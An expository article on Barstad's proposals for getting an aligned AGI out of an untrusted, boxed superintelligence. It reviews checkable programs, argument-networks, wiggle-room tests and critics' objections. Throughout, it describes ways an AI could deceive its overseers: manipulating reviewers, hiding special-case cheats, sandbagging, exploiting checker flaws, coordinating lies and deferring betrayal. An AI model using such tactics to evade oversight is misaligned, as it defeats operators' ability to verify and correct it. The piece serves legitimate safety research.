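# Tor Økland Barstad's proposals for using untrusted AI to build aligned AI

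## What Barstad proposes and the situation he assumes

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual tasks. An AGI is aligned if it reliably does what its operators intend, rather than only appearing to. Most alignment research aims to achieve alignment before anyone builds a superintelligence, a system far more capable than people. Tor Økland Barstad considers the case where that effort comes too late. In 2022 he began *AGI-assisted Alignment*, a series of posts on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two websites for discussing AI risk. In it, he asks whether people could start with a superintelligent AGI they have no reason to trust and end with an aligned one, and he answers "maybe".

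Barstad proposes asking the untrusted system only for outputs that it would find hard to fake, checking them, and using the ones that pass to help check outputs that are harder to check. His posts report no experiments and give no complete algorithm, so they can only be judged on their arguments.

### The series and its author

Barstad is, by his own account, an amateur in the field. He has followed superintelligence as a hobby since 2009 and alignment since 2014. His 2017 master's thesis was about tools for computer-verified chains of inference, and he favors reasoning that a machine can check throughout the series. He says he has no detailed technical understanding of neural networks, and he reasons about AGI from what it could do and what its operators could check.

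Barstad published the opening post, *Getting from an unaligned AGI to an aligned AGI?*, on 21 June 2022. He wrote it as a dialogue with an imaginary friend, who raises many of the objections. *Making it harder for an AGI to "trick" us, with STVs*, published on 9 July, is about narrow programs that people can understand and verify. *Alignment with argument-networks and assessment-predictions*, published on 13 December, covers arguments split into linked pieces that people can review one at a time.

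Barstad did not complete the series as planned. He had promised to cover computable proofs in which every step of inference is explicit, and ways for such proofs to handle vague concepts. In the December post he comes close to both subjects by asking for long arguments in small, checkable steps and for clarification of unclear terms, but he offers no formal system. He noted in a comment that this was not the post on proofs he had intended.

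He had also promised to discuss how people might verify an AI's instructions for action in the physical world, such as copying a strawberry at the molecular level. He left only a long comment on this under the July post, *Some comments regarding first uses of AGI outside of the digital realm*, which he offered as a few thoughts ahead of something more detailed. He suggested that people build the first AI-designed nanomachines inside a sealed enclosure, perhaps by a process that chemistry forces to run slowly, with some means of turning the contents to plasma if anything unexpected happened. He added that he was "very much not a physicist or a chemist". Barstad made notes and revisions into 2023 but never published the more detailed discussion. The series page still describes the series as ongoing.

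### The argument

Barstad begins by conceding that a superintelligence with enough information could predict which answers would look good to its operators, whether or not it shared their aims. If they asked it for the source code of an aligned AGI, written so that people could verify it as easily as possible, they would receive something impressive in either case. They therefore couldn't judge from how impressive the result looked whether the system shared their aims.

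Some requests, however, leave an AI less room for pretence than others. If the operators ask for general advice, a persuasive wrong answer may go unnoticed for years, but if they ask for a proof of a mathematical conjecture, a simple program can find the wrong step in a faulty one. In a passage that Barstad quotes from *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom wrote that finding a proof may take insight beyond human reach, while checking one is mechanical. Bostrom was writing about oracles, AIs that only answer questions, and he suggested asking one to explain, in twenty words or less, any significant flaw in a proposed AI design.

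Requests also differ in how dangerous they are to make. Barstad's two extremes are an AGI with internet access and an AGI that receives only multiplication questions and may answer only yes or no. The useful requests lie between these, and he wants to find ones that carry little danger and leave the AGI little room for pretence.

He builds a loop from this. The operators ask the AGI for a narrow program whose workings they can inspect. If it passes inspection, they have a new capability that they can trust, though they still do not trust the AGI. Some of these capabilities help with verification, such as a program that looks for errors in other programs. The operators can then verify outputs that they could not verify before, so they can safely ask for more in the next round. After enough rounds, they might be able to verify an aligned AGI.

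Barstad acknowledges that much of this has precedents. Eric Drexler's *Comprehensive AI Services as General Intelligence* described how general capability could come from a collection of narrower systems, each with limits on what it does. Steve Omohundro compared safe AI development to building a stone arch, in which a wooden form holds up the stones until the arch can stand by itself. In his scheme, a sequence of provably safe systems helps build more powerful successors. Barstad proposes starting instead with a system that nobody has shown to be safe, and using it to produce the first pieces of scaffolding.

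The claim about proofs is hard to dispute, but the loop is more doubtful because it needs a continuous path of checkable requests from mathematics and small programs to a complete aligned AGI. If at any point the existing tools cannot verify the next useful output, the process stops or continues on trust. Mistakes also carry forward, because a faulty checker accepted early will approve faulty outputs later. Barstad's main protection is to have several AI systems, and people where possible, write their own versions of every component, which the operators would then compare. The operators would also track every change made on an AI's suggestion and what the whole system would have produced without it. His imaginary friend replies that combining many techniques that each help a little does not show that the whole is safe, and that complicated and vague proposals are hard to criticise. Barstad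 accepts much of this. He calls his proposal an outline and denies having "detailed and watertight arguments" for the whole route.

Barstad thinks the risk along the way would be "way less than 50%" if people carried out his suggestions faithfully. He gives no derivation, and the risk depends on the number of steps, which nobody knows. If each step has an independent probability *p* of a fatal mistake, the probability of at least one in *n* steps is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Over fifty steps, that is about 39 per cent if *p* is 1 per cent, and about 5 per cent if *p* is 0.1 per cent. The estimate therefore assumes either a short path or extremely good checks.

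Barstad defends the project on the grounds that even a risk of this size might be worth taking if the alternatives were worse. He regards it as a contingency plan, which would leave a team with less to improvise if the first superintelligence arrived before a solution to alignment. He also thinks that a team which believed it had solved alignment could use the same methods as an extra layer of assurance. This second use is easier to defend, because the methods need only catch some errors that would otherwise get through. When his imaginary friend suspects him of looking for a way around the alignment problem, Barstad answers that the best outcome by far is a first superintelligence that is aligned from the start. He compares his position to supporting both cuts in carbon emissions and research on geoengineering.

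### The situation he assumes

Barstad assumes a favorable starting situation in which the operators have boxed the AGI, meaning they run it cut off from the internet and other systems, with tight limits on what it can output. He assumes that the box holds, at least against direct escape through something like a security flaw in the operating system. He also assumes that the operators know the system is superintelligent and had the foresight to box it well before it became so.

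The imaginary friend points out that any of this could fail. A system might hide its abilities, so that nobody thinks to box it. It might also act on the physical world from inside a computer, for example by generating radio waves through its computations. Barstad agrees and sets these cases aside to get on with his subject. This is legitimate in a thought experiment, but his estimate of the risk therefore leaves out much of what people fear from a superintelligence.

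Barstad does discuss one part of boxing, the limit on output. *Getting from an unaligned AGI to an aligned AGI?* opens with a warning from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on AI risk, that a sufficiently powerful AI could turn any medium-bandwidth channel of influence into overwhelming power. Barstad responds by proposing to narrow the channel. For instance, an AGI that reviews code might be allowed to highlight suspect passages and supply inputs that cause misbehaviour, but not to write explanations. The imaginary friend points out that an example input can itself be text. Highlighting also directs the reader's attention, which is how stage magicians work. Narrowing the channel reduces the AGI's influence on its operators but does not remove it, and Barstad claims only a reduction.

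He also leaned towards a fast takeoff, in which AI rises rapidly from modest abilities, such as being unable to drive a car reliably, to superintelligence. In that case, AI would give little help with alignment before it became dangerous. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher whom Barstad quotes at length, expected AI systems to speed up alignment research a great deal before they could cause a catastrophe, by proposing ideas, finding problems in them and suggesting repairs. Barstad found both views plausible, but his intuitions were closer to Yudkowsky's. He wrote that early help would be preferable, but he chose to think about worlds without it.

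Several writers on LessWrong have since discussed the possibility of early help. The site's *AI-Assisted Alignment* page lists Marius Hobbhahn's *We should try to automate AI safety work asap*, from April 2025, and a May 2026 post by Chamod Kalupahana on which fields of technical safety research AI will automate first. In January 2026 Jan Wehner asked whether automated alignment research would arrive before a takeoff, which is much the same question Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about.

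If weaker systems do help first, a boxed superintelligence will not be the natural case to plan for, but the rest of Barstad's argument would hold. Weaker systems might help with alignment without solving it, so people would still need a contingency plan, and they could practice its checks on capable systems that were not yet superintelligent.

### Objections to the starting point

Few people responded to the series. On LessWrong, the three posts have 14, 15 and 10 points from readers' votes, and seven, five and five comments. Barstad wrote most of the seven himself. John Wentworth's *Godzilla Strategies*, which criticizes plans to set one powerful AI against another, appeared ten days before the first post and has 176 points and 72 comments. The limited response to Barstad's posts is little evidence of whether he is right, but it does mean that few people have criticized his ideas.

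John Maxwell was one of the few. He told Barstad that he had some similar ideas himself and that a pessimist might make a better critic. He also urged huge cuts, because he thought a two-paragraph summary would have been enough for him to make most of the same comments. Barstad added a summary, but his later posts were longer. The first had an estimated reading time of 9 minutes, and the next two had 22 and 45.

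Maxwell's main objection was that boxing is hard, and that this includes the limit on output. Someone or something has to check that each output keeps within the limit. If a person does it, the AGI could include information that harms or manipulates whoever reads it, or write code that seems to do one thing and does another. If a program or another AI does it, the AGI could exploit a flaw in the checker that its makers had not noticed. He compared Barstad's approach to the low-bandwidth oracle, an idea of the researcher Stuart Armstrong's in which an AI answers questions through a channel too narrow to carry much besides the answer. Barstad could not remember having come across it, and agreed that the two overlapped. (Maxwell also doubted that machine-checkable proofs would be of much use without the right specification of what to prove.)

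Maxwell concluded that such measures give only probabilistic safety, which can still be worth having "if we stack a lot of them together in the right way", and Barstad agreed. Three checks that each miss one deception in ten will together miss one in a thousand if their failures are independent, but they may still miss one in ten if they share a blind spot. An opponent searching for deceptions that work will look for such a blind spot, and a superintelligence is likely to find it if it exists. Barstad prefers checks built on different principles and by different makers, which is the right sort of answer, but it doesn't give the operators a way to know when the checks differ enough.

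Another reader doubted that a superintelligence's output would look helpful, since people might be so far from solving alignment that nothing would look helpful to them, or only something completely wrong would. Barstad replied that training would select for systems whose work looks good. If an AI wrote code that was obviously harder to read than it needed to be, its developers would notice and adjust it. He allowed that a system might pretend to be less capable than it was in ways people wouldn't notice. His reply is fair for readable code, where people can see room for improvement, but much weaker for a theory of alignment, where they may have no idea what a better answer would look like. Barstad called the worse possibility, that only the wrong thing would look right, a major worry and one of the main problems the series was meant to address.

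The most basic objection to Barstad's plan is that a superintelligence would already have to be aligned to want to help solve alignment. A reader raised this with him in the comments on a LessWrong post about security mindset, the habit of assuming that an adversary will find any weakness. Barstad answered that the superintelligence need not want to help. He argued that if it seeks only a high reward signal, it might get the most reward by seizing control of the world, but if it can neither do that nor trick its operators, its next best option is to give them answers they will reward. The reader still thought the plan "extremely dangerous and extremely unlikely to work", but hoped to be wrong.

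Barstad's answer is sound for the AI he describes, which cares about reward for its current task. But an AI that plans further ahead might accept a low reward now to get an opportunity later, or answer honestly for a long time and then cheat once, on the request that matters.

*Smart AIs Spot Lies and Opportunities*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), raises a related objection. It argues that making an AI solve alignment and hand over the solution, when it would prefer not to, is a subtle way of trying to fool it, and that smart AIs are hard to fool. Barstad's central argument requires that a good answer be the AI's best remaining option. An AI that understood its position perfectly would reach the same conclusion, so the argument does not depend on fooling it. Some of his safeguards, however, do depend on the AI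 not knowing things that a superintelligence might well guess. He would keep one copy of the system from knowing what the operators had asked another, and he would not tell the AI that designs the nanomachines about the enclosure around them.

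## Asking for checkable programs instead of answers

Barstad's main way of giving an AGI less room to pretend is to ask it for a program that produces answers, rather than for the answers. He calls such a program an STV (Specialized Transparent Verifiable Program) and treats all three properties as matters of degree.

A specialized program handles only a narrow range of tasks, perhaps a single type of question in a fixed format. A transparent program is as easy to understand as its task allows. Barstad wants modular code with diagrams and plain descriptions, and he would allow a neural network inside the program only with tight limits on what it does and what it can influence. A program is verifiable if people can check its behaviour by mathematical proof, by testing its individual functions, or by comparing its output with data the AGI did not have when it wrote the program.

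His introductory example is chess. If the operators ask the AGI to recommend a move and explain it, an AGI with a reason to mislead them about that position could choose a subtly bad move and defend it persuasively. If they instead ask for a program that searches for good moves in any position, the AGI has to commit to a general method before it knows which positions they care about. To spoil one particular move, it must put a flaw into that method, where a reader of the code may notice it. The operators can also test whether the program beats other chess programs while using less computation. They don't need to understand chess as well as the AGI does, because the rules determine who has won.

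Barstad's imaginary friend objects that the real world is much messier than a board game, and Barstad agrees. Even in chess, a program that wins nearly all its games could contain a deliberate error that appears only in a rare position.

### Defences against hidden misbehaviour

Barstad leaves open whether people could ever rule out hidden misbehaviour, but he looks for ways to make it harder. One way is to prefer general methods to special cases. A calculator with separate circuitry for 237 + 418 would be suspicious, because its ordinary method of addition already covers that sum. He suggests building some STVs solely to look for ways to make other STVs simpler and more general.

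He also wants proofs that two pieces of code behave alike. Programmers rely on such equivalences informally, for example when they replace *a + b* with *b + a* because both are numbers. (If they were text, many languages would join them, and the order would matter.) The AGI only has to supply a machine-checkable proof for the pair in question, so it doesn't matter that no general procedure can decide whether every pair of programs behaves alike. If anyone then finds an input on which the two programs differ, the proof is wrong, and so probably is the system that accepted it. With a sound proof, the operators could swap the AGI's code for a more readable version and know that they had not changed what it does, though both versions could still be wrong in the same way.

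The AGI also does not need to write all the code. It could supply a high-level specification, and STVs that people had already verified could write the modules. A program that receives only a request to sort a list gets little information about the larger system's purpose, so it has little opportunity to sabotage that system. Barstad adds a test in which one STV turns code into a description, an independent one turns the description back into code, and the cycle repeats. If the code's behaviour changes along the way, either a translator is faulty or the description leaves something out.

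He would go further and ask for programs that write programs. For example, operators who want a simulation of an animal's brain could ask for a program that derives it from the animal's DNA, without giving that program any direct information about brains. The same program might also predict the workings of the gut or the details of a flower, which people could check. A falsehood about brains would then have to fit within a general account of how organisms develop. This is far beyond anything people can now build, and every extra layer adds another program to verify, but it gives the operators more outputs to test.

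Finally, Barstad would seek an answer to the same question by many routes and trust it more if the results agree. The operators might ask one copy of the AGI for the answer, another for a program that produces it, and a third for a program that writes such programs. This is a good way to catch accidental errors and uncoordinated lies. It protects less well against copies of one AGI with a common goal, because each copy might work out the same best lie without communicating with the others. Even different AGIs might choose the same lie if it is obviously the most useful one.

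### How much a readable program can do

The imaginary friend objects that many useful tasks seem to require general intelligence, and that an STV that could do them might be as hard to check as an AGI. The friend also recalls the expert systems of early AI research, whose hand-written rules could not cope with the complexity of the world. Barstad answers that a superintelligence could write far more and far better rules than any human team, though he says only that his "gut feeling is somewhat optimistic".

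A reader of Barstad's July post thought programs that write programs were potentially an important path, and suggested existing work to make the discussion concrete. DreamCoder learns to solve problems by writing small programs and building a library of reusable parts. Deep symbolic regression trains a neural network to find a formula that fits a set of data. The reader also mentioned code-writing language models such as GitHub Copilot, and acknowledged that all of these had simpler, shorter-term aims than Barstad's. In each case, a system that is hard to understand produces something that may be easy to understand, which is the relationship Barstad wants between an AGI and an STV. Barstad replied by asking whether anyone could prove that a module reasons about only one part of a subject without indirectly taking the rest into account.

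These examples show that the relationship is possible for small problems, but commenters in other LessWrong discussions have doubted that it would hold for large ones. One accepted that program synthesis can produce a readable toy model of handwritten characters, but feared that a realistic system might be a billion times more complicated and no longer readable. Another imagined an army of superintelligent programmers writing a chatbot entirely by hand, and thought it might work in familiar situations but would fail against an adversary who could create unfamiliar ones. That is a serious problem for Barstad because his programs must work in the presence of an adversary.

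### Inputs that nobody can safely test

In a later comment on LessWrong, Barstad distinguished tasks inside a "test range", where people can check a program's output safely and reliably, from tasks outside it. Finding prime numbers is inside the range, because a simple program can confirm that a number is prime. Predicting how people will answer questions that other people wrote is also inside it. Predicting how people will respond to text by an AGI is outside it, as is judging whether a set of instructions would produce a machine that copies strawberries at the molecular level. Barstad conceded that most of the requests that would help are outside the test range. A program might therefore behave perfectly on the tasks people can check and misbehave on the rest.

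His most distinctive answer is to reward short code. He imagines an AI that must write a program to calculate the area of a square from its side length, with tests that cover only sides between 3.2 and 4.77. The AI wants people to believe that a square with sides of 10 has an area of 43 instead of 100. The tests can't prevent this, because 10 is outside their range. But the AI also earns points for brevity, and it is competing with a rival that is trying to win.

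With *s* for the side, the honest formula in a language such as Python is `s*s`, which has three characters. A compact version of the cheat is `s*s-57*(s==10)`, which has fourteen because it needs a special case for 10. The comparison in brackets counts as 1 when *s* is 10 and as 0 otherwise. Both formulas pass every test, so the shorter one wins. The AI couldn't avoid the special case by finding another polynomial that gives 43 at 10, because a polynomial that equals *s*² throughout an interval equals it everywhere. Any polynomial that gives 43 at 10 must therefore be wrong somewhere between 3.2 and 4.77.

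This works when the honest rule is also the shortest rule that passes the tests, which Barstad admits isn't always the case. He adds that pressure for short code can even make a program overfit, or fit the tested cases at the expense of the others. Suppose a shop gives a discount on orders of more than 100 items, and the tests cover only orders of up to 50. The shortest program that passes them leaves out the discount, so it gets the price of every discounted order wrong even though nobody has cheated.

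To detect overfitting, Barstad would sometimes run the competition with a smaller test range than necessary. If the programs then gave different predictions, they had probably fitted the tests too closely. This check would expose the shop program if the operators could test some orders above 100, but it can't expose an exception that begins beyond the largest range anyone can test.

He also proposes asking whether anyone can rewrite a program, without making it longer, so that its output stays as good inside the test range but changes outside it. If so, the tests and the limit on length do not determine what the program does where nobody can check, and people should trust it less. This check is appealing because nobody needs to know the right answer for the untested inputs. But it only shows whether the requirements lead to a single answer, not whether that answer is right. The shop program,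 for example, would probably pass, because adding any rule about large orders would make it longer.

The AIs also have to be really competing. If both are trying to convince people of the false area, both can include the extra eleven characters and neither loses. And since nobody can generally prove that a long program is the shortest possible, an AI that compresses code better than its rival could use the characters it saves to add a cheat.

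### Programs that predict human judgments

The hardest STVs to obtain would be programs that predict what a person would think of an argument or a piece of code. Barstad needs them because people cannot read everything an AGI produces, and because reading it may be dangerous if a superintelligence has written it to manipulate them. He would also use the predictions to score arguments.

The imaginary friend points out that people are themselves general intelligences, so a program that predicts them can hardly be narrow. Barstad replies that if a cooperative person in a room were answering simple multiplication questions, a calculator would predict the answers without any model of the person's brain. He offers this only as weak proof that such prediction is possible in restricted situations, and leaves open whether it can be done for useful tasks in a form that people can verify. He considers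 full brain emulations, looser approximations of them, and large collections of hand-coded rules about how people respond in a given domain. The program could decline to answer when it was unsure. He also warns that an emulation might be conscious and suffer, and wants developers to avoid running any that could be conscious.

The operators can check a prediction of how a person will answer a question by asking the question. For the most important predictions, though, the question contains AGI-written material, and asking it exposes someone to the influence that the program should keep away from people. Barstad would start with human-written material and move cautiously to AGI-written material that seemed innocuous, such as pure mathematics. He would keep the reviewers away from the internet and the AGI's operators for a limited period, so that a manipulated reviewer could do little harm.

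This leaves many predictions that nobody would be willing to test. For these he proposes "Bayes-games", in which AIs compete to predict the results of experiments and state how confident they are. The scoring rewards confident predictions that are right but penalises overconfidence. Barstad gives no formula, but the logarithmic score has the property he wants. It gives a forecaster ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the forecaster assigned to the answer that turns out to be correct. A forecaster that believes an answer has a 90 per cent chance of being correct has an expected score of about −0.33 if it reports 90 per cent and about −0.47 if it reports 99 per cent, so exaggerating its confidence lowers its expected score.

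Competition gives each AI a reason to search for its rival's worst predictions, which helps if these are rare. In one version, each AI submits a whole prediction program and looks for experiments on which the other's program will fail. In the most elaborate version, the AIs submit general statements from which a computer can derive predictions, and must account for more than the final result. If the experiment simulates a ball, an AI must state how the ball's position in one frame of video follows from earlier frames, as well as where the ball ends up. If the experiment is a person answering a question, the data could include eye movements or brain scans. Barstad compares this to cross-examining a witness, because asking a liar more questions gives more chances to find a contradiction.

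The imaginary friend objects that the AIs could guess which experiments nobody will run and neglect accuracy there. Barstad accepts that they might guess this with high confidence, but he relies on the competition for short, general code to put dishonest AIs at a disadvantage even then. He would also rehearse the games in areas such as simulated physics, where the operators could artificially restrict the tests and then check whether the results misled them about what lay outside the restriction.

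A good record in physics would be encouraging, but it might not carry over to people. A reviewer might judge ordinary text sensibly and still be fooled by text that a superintelligence had designed to deceive. Like the shop's discount, this weakness would appear only in cases the tests didn't cover, so the shortest program that predicted responses to safe text would leave it out.

Predicting expert judgment is difficult even without an adversary. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether AI models could tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers preferred. The researchers discussed their disagreements before settling on scores, and the benchmark kept only judgments in which they reported strong confidence. Anthropic's model Fable 5 matched the researchers on 60 per cent of 92 pairs, compared with 50 per cent for guessing and the paper's estimate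 of 77 per cent for experienced researchers. If the pairs are independent, the model's standard error is about five percentage points, so the result is barely distinguishable from guessing.

A LessWrong reader thought *TASTE* underestimated both the researchers and the model, since the researchers seemed to have spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and the model did little reasoning and could not search the web. More importantly, the result doesn't apply directly to Barstad's idea, because the benchmark concerns whole proposals, and judging those requires guessing which research will turn out to matter. Barstad wants to predict judgments about small steps, such as whether a conclusion follows from two stated assumptions. Careful people agree much more often about these, which should make their answers easier to predict. His programs could also abstain, unlike a model that has to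 choose between two proposals. The result is therefore strong evidence against using predicted judgments of whole alignment plans, but much weaker evidence against predicting judgments of single steps.

Barstad also wants to predict the judgments of particular reviewers, because some people are harder to fool than others. *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (2026) addresses a version of that problem. In its evaluation, a system sees 15 of a researcher's choices between proposals and must predict ten more. A prediction counts only if it stays correct when the two proposals are swapped, which guards against a system that favors whichever comes first. The test covers seven researchers, so it is a small start on what Barstad would need, and it too concerns whole proposals.

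### Knowing what to prove

Even perfect verification would show only that a program meets its specification, which is why John Maxwell had doubts about machine-checkable proofs. In his comment on *Getting from an unaligned AGI to an aligned AGI?*, he quoted the view that finding the right specification is among the biggest challenges in formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves things about programs. He added that this task seemed harder to hand over to an unfriendly AI.

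Suppose the specification for a sorting program requires only that its output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. People noticed long ago that the specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input. But nobody has a comparable specification for an aligned AGI, and an untrusted AGI could exploit whatever people forgot to include.

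The other obstacle is the labor of writing proofs that a machine can check, which Barstad thought AI might remove. In a comment on *Alignment with argument networks and assessment predictions*, he argued that people formalize so little of their reasoning because it isn't worth their time, and that this might change if AIs did the work. He called himself "agnostic" about how far such proofs could extend beyond mathematics.

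Maxwell's objection would still apply even if proofs were easy to produce. A machine can check a proof that a program meets its specification, whoever wrote the proof, but someone or something still has to write the specification.

Barstad's partial answer is to have STVs search for programs that fit the same description but behave in significantly different ways. In the sorting example, the search would find both a real sorting program and the one that returns nothing, showing the operators that their description was incomplete. This method finds ambiguities if the search is thorough, but it does not detect a clear description that is wrong. People also still have to decide which program they wanted.

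The objection is therefore much stronger against some STVs than others. It hardly affects a program that rewrites code without changing its behaviour, because the original code serves as the specification. Maxwell himself thought using AI to make software more reliable was a good and tractable aim. The objection is close to decisive, though, against any plan for an aligned AGI that begins by writing down what to prove. Barstad's human-predicting programs could get around this by letting the operators ask what careful people would accept instead of defining a good design in advance. But careful people may accept something false, especially when a superintelligence has chosen what to show them.

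## Scoring arguments and testing whether the score can be fooled

Barstad tries to reduce this danger by restricting the form in which an AGI may argue, and then testing whether arguments in that form can persuade people of opposite conclusions. He set out the idea in his December post. He developed it in comments and in an unfinished draft, *What if Debate and Factored Cognition had a (mutated) baby?*, which he has marked as outdated. (The title refers to debate, in which two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge, and factored cognition, which splits a hard task into small parts.)

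### How an argument-network works

An argument-network is an argument split into linked nodes that people can review one at a time. Each node contains either an assumption or one step of reasoning. A step lists the assumptions it uses, states a conclusion and explains why the conclusion follows. Two nodes are linked when the conclusion of one is among the assumptions of the other, and the AGI must mark each link so that a program can follow it.

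A node might contain one step of the proof that there is always a larger prime number, or the claim that no code fitting a certain pattern would ever delete a file. The AGI would have to define unclear terms and mark what each pronoun refers to. Barstad thinks a person might sometimes need 30 to 60 minutes to review even a fairly small step, so programs would predict most reviews. He assumes for the sake of argument that an AGI can split its reasoning this finely.

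Barstad would also limit the AGI to a short list of templates, each of which fixes the wording of one type of argument and should apply to many subjects. He thinks it is safer to list what an AGI may say than what it may not. His toy example, slightly simplified, is: Socrates counts as human; everything that counts as human counts as mortal; therefore Socrates counts as mortal. The AGI can choose only the name and the two categories. The score-function rates how far a network deserves trust, and a strict one would give zero to any network with a node that fits no template.

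Templates leave little room for rhetoric, but they do not prevent false assumptions or words used in more than one sense. "The riverside is a bank, and every bank lends money" fits the Socrates template and leads to the conclusion that the riverside lends money. Barstad therefore adds standard questions about the nodes themselves, such as whether a definition has more than one plausible interpretation or whether an argument relies on an unlisted assumption. Programs would predict people's answers to these questions too.

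The score would depend heavily on whether reviewers would agree with each node and how confident they would be. A program that can predict a person's answers can also estimate how easily an AI could lead that person to accept contradictory claims, so Barstad suggests that the score-function could give more weight to people who are hard to fool. Disagreement among these people could also be a warning that something is wrong with a node, for instance if one per cent of them reject it when fewer than one in a thousand reject a typical node. In the draft, Barstad also suggests predicting how people would answer under good conditions, such as after a reminder of common mistakes or with high blood sugar.

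Resistance to contradiction is an imperfect sign of good judgment, though, because a dogmatic reviewer who always gives the same wrong answer is very hard to lead into a contradiction.

### Combining the nodes

Barstad suggests scoring the network by first estimating the probability that each node is wrong. The score-function would also estimate how errors depend on one another, since two nodes that contain nearly the same step will probably be right or wrong together. It would then run a Monte Carlo simulation of many random trials. In each trial, it would remove nodes at random according to their probabilities of error and check whether the remaining nodes still lead from the assumptions to the conclusion. The network would get a high score if they do in most trials.

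Barstad gives no figures, but a simple example shows why the shape of the network matters. Suppose a conclusion depends on a chain of 200 steps, each with a 99.9 per cent probability of being sound, and that errors are independent. The whole chain then has a probability of 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 82 per cent, of being sound. If a second, independent chain of the same kind leads to the same conclusion, the probability that at least one chain is sound is about 97 per cent. But if the two chains share 150 of their 200 steps, an error in any shared step breaks both, and the probability that at least one is sound is only about 86 per cent.

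This calculation assumes that errors happen by accident. If an AGI is looking for a network with a bad step that looks sound, 99.9 per cent could be right for the average step but badly wrong for that one.

### Wiggle room and reach

A critic on LessWrong objected that the proposal had no built-in way to check whether the reviewers were answering correctly. Barstad's main answer is to look for contradictions. For a given score-function and threshold for a high score, there is wiggle room if AIs can build high-scoring networks both for a claim and for its negation. The more claims this is true of, the more wiggle room there is. In the draft, he also suggests counting how many steps an AI needs to reach a contradiction, to see whether a new rule has made this harder.

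Reach is the range of questions on which AIs can build a high-scoring network for at least one side. Barstad measures reach as well as wiggle room because a score-function that gives zero to everything has no wiggle room but is useless. The two goals can conflict. For example, allowing only unambiguous terms will probably reduce wiggle room but puts many questions out of reach. He thinks low wiggle room might be achievable in mathematics and computer science but hard to achieve elsewhere.

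In one of his simplest examples, an AI can argue that 97 is not a prime number only by supplying a list of integers whose product is 97. The requirement is too loose as he words it, because 1 and 97 satisfy it. If the integers must be strictly between 1 and 97, no AI can meet the requirement, however persuasive it is.

A harder example is P=NP, the claim that a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. The operators ask for the highest-scoring network that argues for P=NP and the highest-scoring one that argues for P≠NP. If only one scores highly, the operators have some evidence for its conclusion. If neither does, the method can't settle the question. If both do, at least one high-scoring network is wrong, so the score is unreliable. Barstad calls this failing visibly. The operators learn that an AGI can fool the reviewers, and they don't need to know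 the answer or expose anyone to its arguments to find out.

The operators can also test a single network by giving it to a second AI, which adds its own nodes and merges any that are identical. The second AI succeeds if the combined network contains high-scoring nodes with contradictory conclusions and at least one of those nodes comes from the original network. This could expose a false step whose consequences the first AI had left out.

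People would struggle to write a score-function that survives these tests, so Barstad would have AIs propose score-functions and would reward those with little wiggle room and wide reach. He accepts Yudkowsky's view that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors", but adds that people also get things right in predictable ways. He compares this to magicians setting rules for other magicians. There are many tricks but far fewer techniques behind them, so a magician would know which rules make an audience hard to fool. The rules might ban cards, require a particular ball and cup, and require slow-motion filming from several angles. Similarly, an AGI that understands how to mislead people also understands which restrictions would prevent that.

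### When a consistent score is wrong

Little wiggle room does not guarantee that high-scoring conclusions are true. A score-function could give a high score to any network whose conclusion is P=NP. It would never give high scores to both sides, but it would be worthless. Barstad's imaginary friend and the critic on LessWrong both raise this problem. Barstad agreed that low wiggle room is "a necessary but not sufficient condition".

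Barstad argues that a score-function with low wiggle room must have at least one of three properties: it picks out reliable human judgments, it is intelligent enough to reason its way towards conclusions it favors, or someone has written a bias towards particular conclusions into it. He wants restrictions that make the first the only practical way to achieve low wiggle room.

Under these restrictions, AIs would have to build score-functions with a "function-builder", which might let them combine approved pieces of code, or only set a few parameters. Each part of the score-function would receive as little information as possible. The part that rates a node would have no access to the rest of the network, and might receive only the node's template and the predicted answers to questions about it. The part that combines the ratings would get no information about what any node is about. Ideally,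 no part would have enough information to determine which conclusion the network supports.

The code would also have to be short, which leaves no room for general intelligence or a long list of favored conclusions. The separate programs that predict people's answers would not count towards the code's length.

An AI could still bias the score through its choice of questions. It might ask reviewers "Is it concluded here that P≠NP?" and subtract points if they would say yes. Barstad would prevent this by limiting the AI to a list of questions that people had written, or by asking reviewers about the AI's questions. Suppose a node assumes that 4 is a prime number. Reviewers could say whether they agree, whether the node's meaning is clear, and whether the question about clarity seems aimed at a narrow topic. The question about P≠NP should fail this last test. Barstad would also limit the number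 of questions a score-function can use, perhaps to 40, so that including a question designed to favor one conclusion would mean leaving out a more generally useful one.

He then proposes testing the restrictions by measuring wiggle room across the family of score-functions they allow. The AIs look for two score-functions in the family that each have little wiggle room, where one gives a high score to a network for P=NP and the other to a network for P≠NP. Finding such a pair would show that the restrictions allow consistent but wrong score-functions. The operators can repeat the test with different limits on code length, templates and questions. Barstad expects the score-functions to agree more as the restrictions become stricter, if the operators' assumptions are right.

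He supports this with an analogy: a bowl that holds water except on Sunday afternoons should be harder to make than one that never leaks. A deceptive score-function would survive the test only if being wrong in a few special cases were easier than being right in general. If the two were equally easy, AIs could submit score-functions of both kinds, and their disagreement would expose the problem. This is Barstad's best argument, because it shows how the operators could detect a bias without knowing which score-function has it. It works only if some other high-scoring member of the family lacks the bias.

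His elimination also leaves out the possibility that people are consistently wrong. Two centuries ago, careful mathematicians would probably have accepted every step of an argument that the angles of any triangle in physical space add up to exactly 180 degrees, and rejected some assumption in any argument to the contrary. According to general relativity, the sum can differ slightly near a massive body. A score-function that relied on those mathematicians would have had little wiggle room on this question and given the wrong answer. It could have been short and general, with no conclusion written into it, and the other score-functions in its family would have agreed with it because they relied on the same people.

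The programs that predict people's answers could also introduce a shared bias. If every score-function uses the same program, and its predictions on one subject are wrong in the same direction, all the scores will be wrong in that direction. Limiting the length of the score-function does not prevent this, because the limit does not cover the prediction program.

Barstad's partial reply is that claims about the world are connected, so a false belief has many consequences, and some may conflict with other things reviewers accept or with experiments people can safely run. He would require score-functions to give correct answers wherever people can check. An AI searching for contradictions might have found a conflict between the mathematicians' assumption and astronomical observations. This is a good reason to expect fewer shared errors on subjects with plenty of evidence, but it is much less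 reassuring about how a superintelligence would behave outside its box, because nobody can safely test that.

The critic also asked why human-made restrictions would help if the people making them did not really understand what they were doing. Barstad's tests would reveal some bad restrictions, but people would still have to decide which families to test and which patterns count as success.

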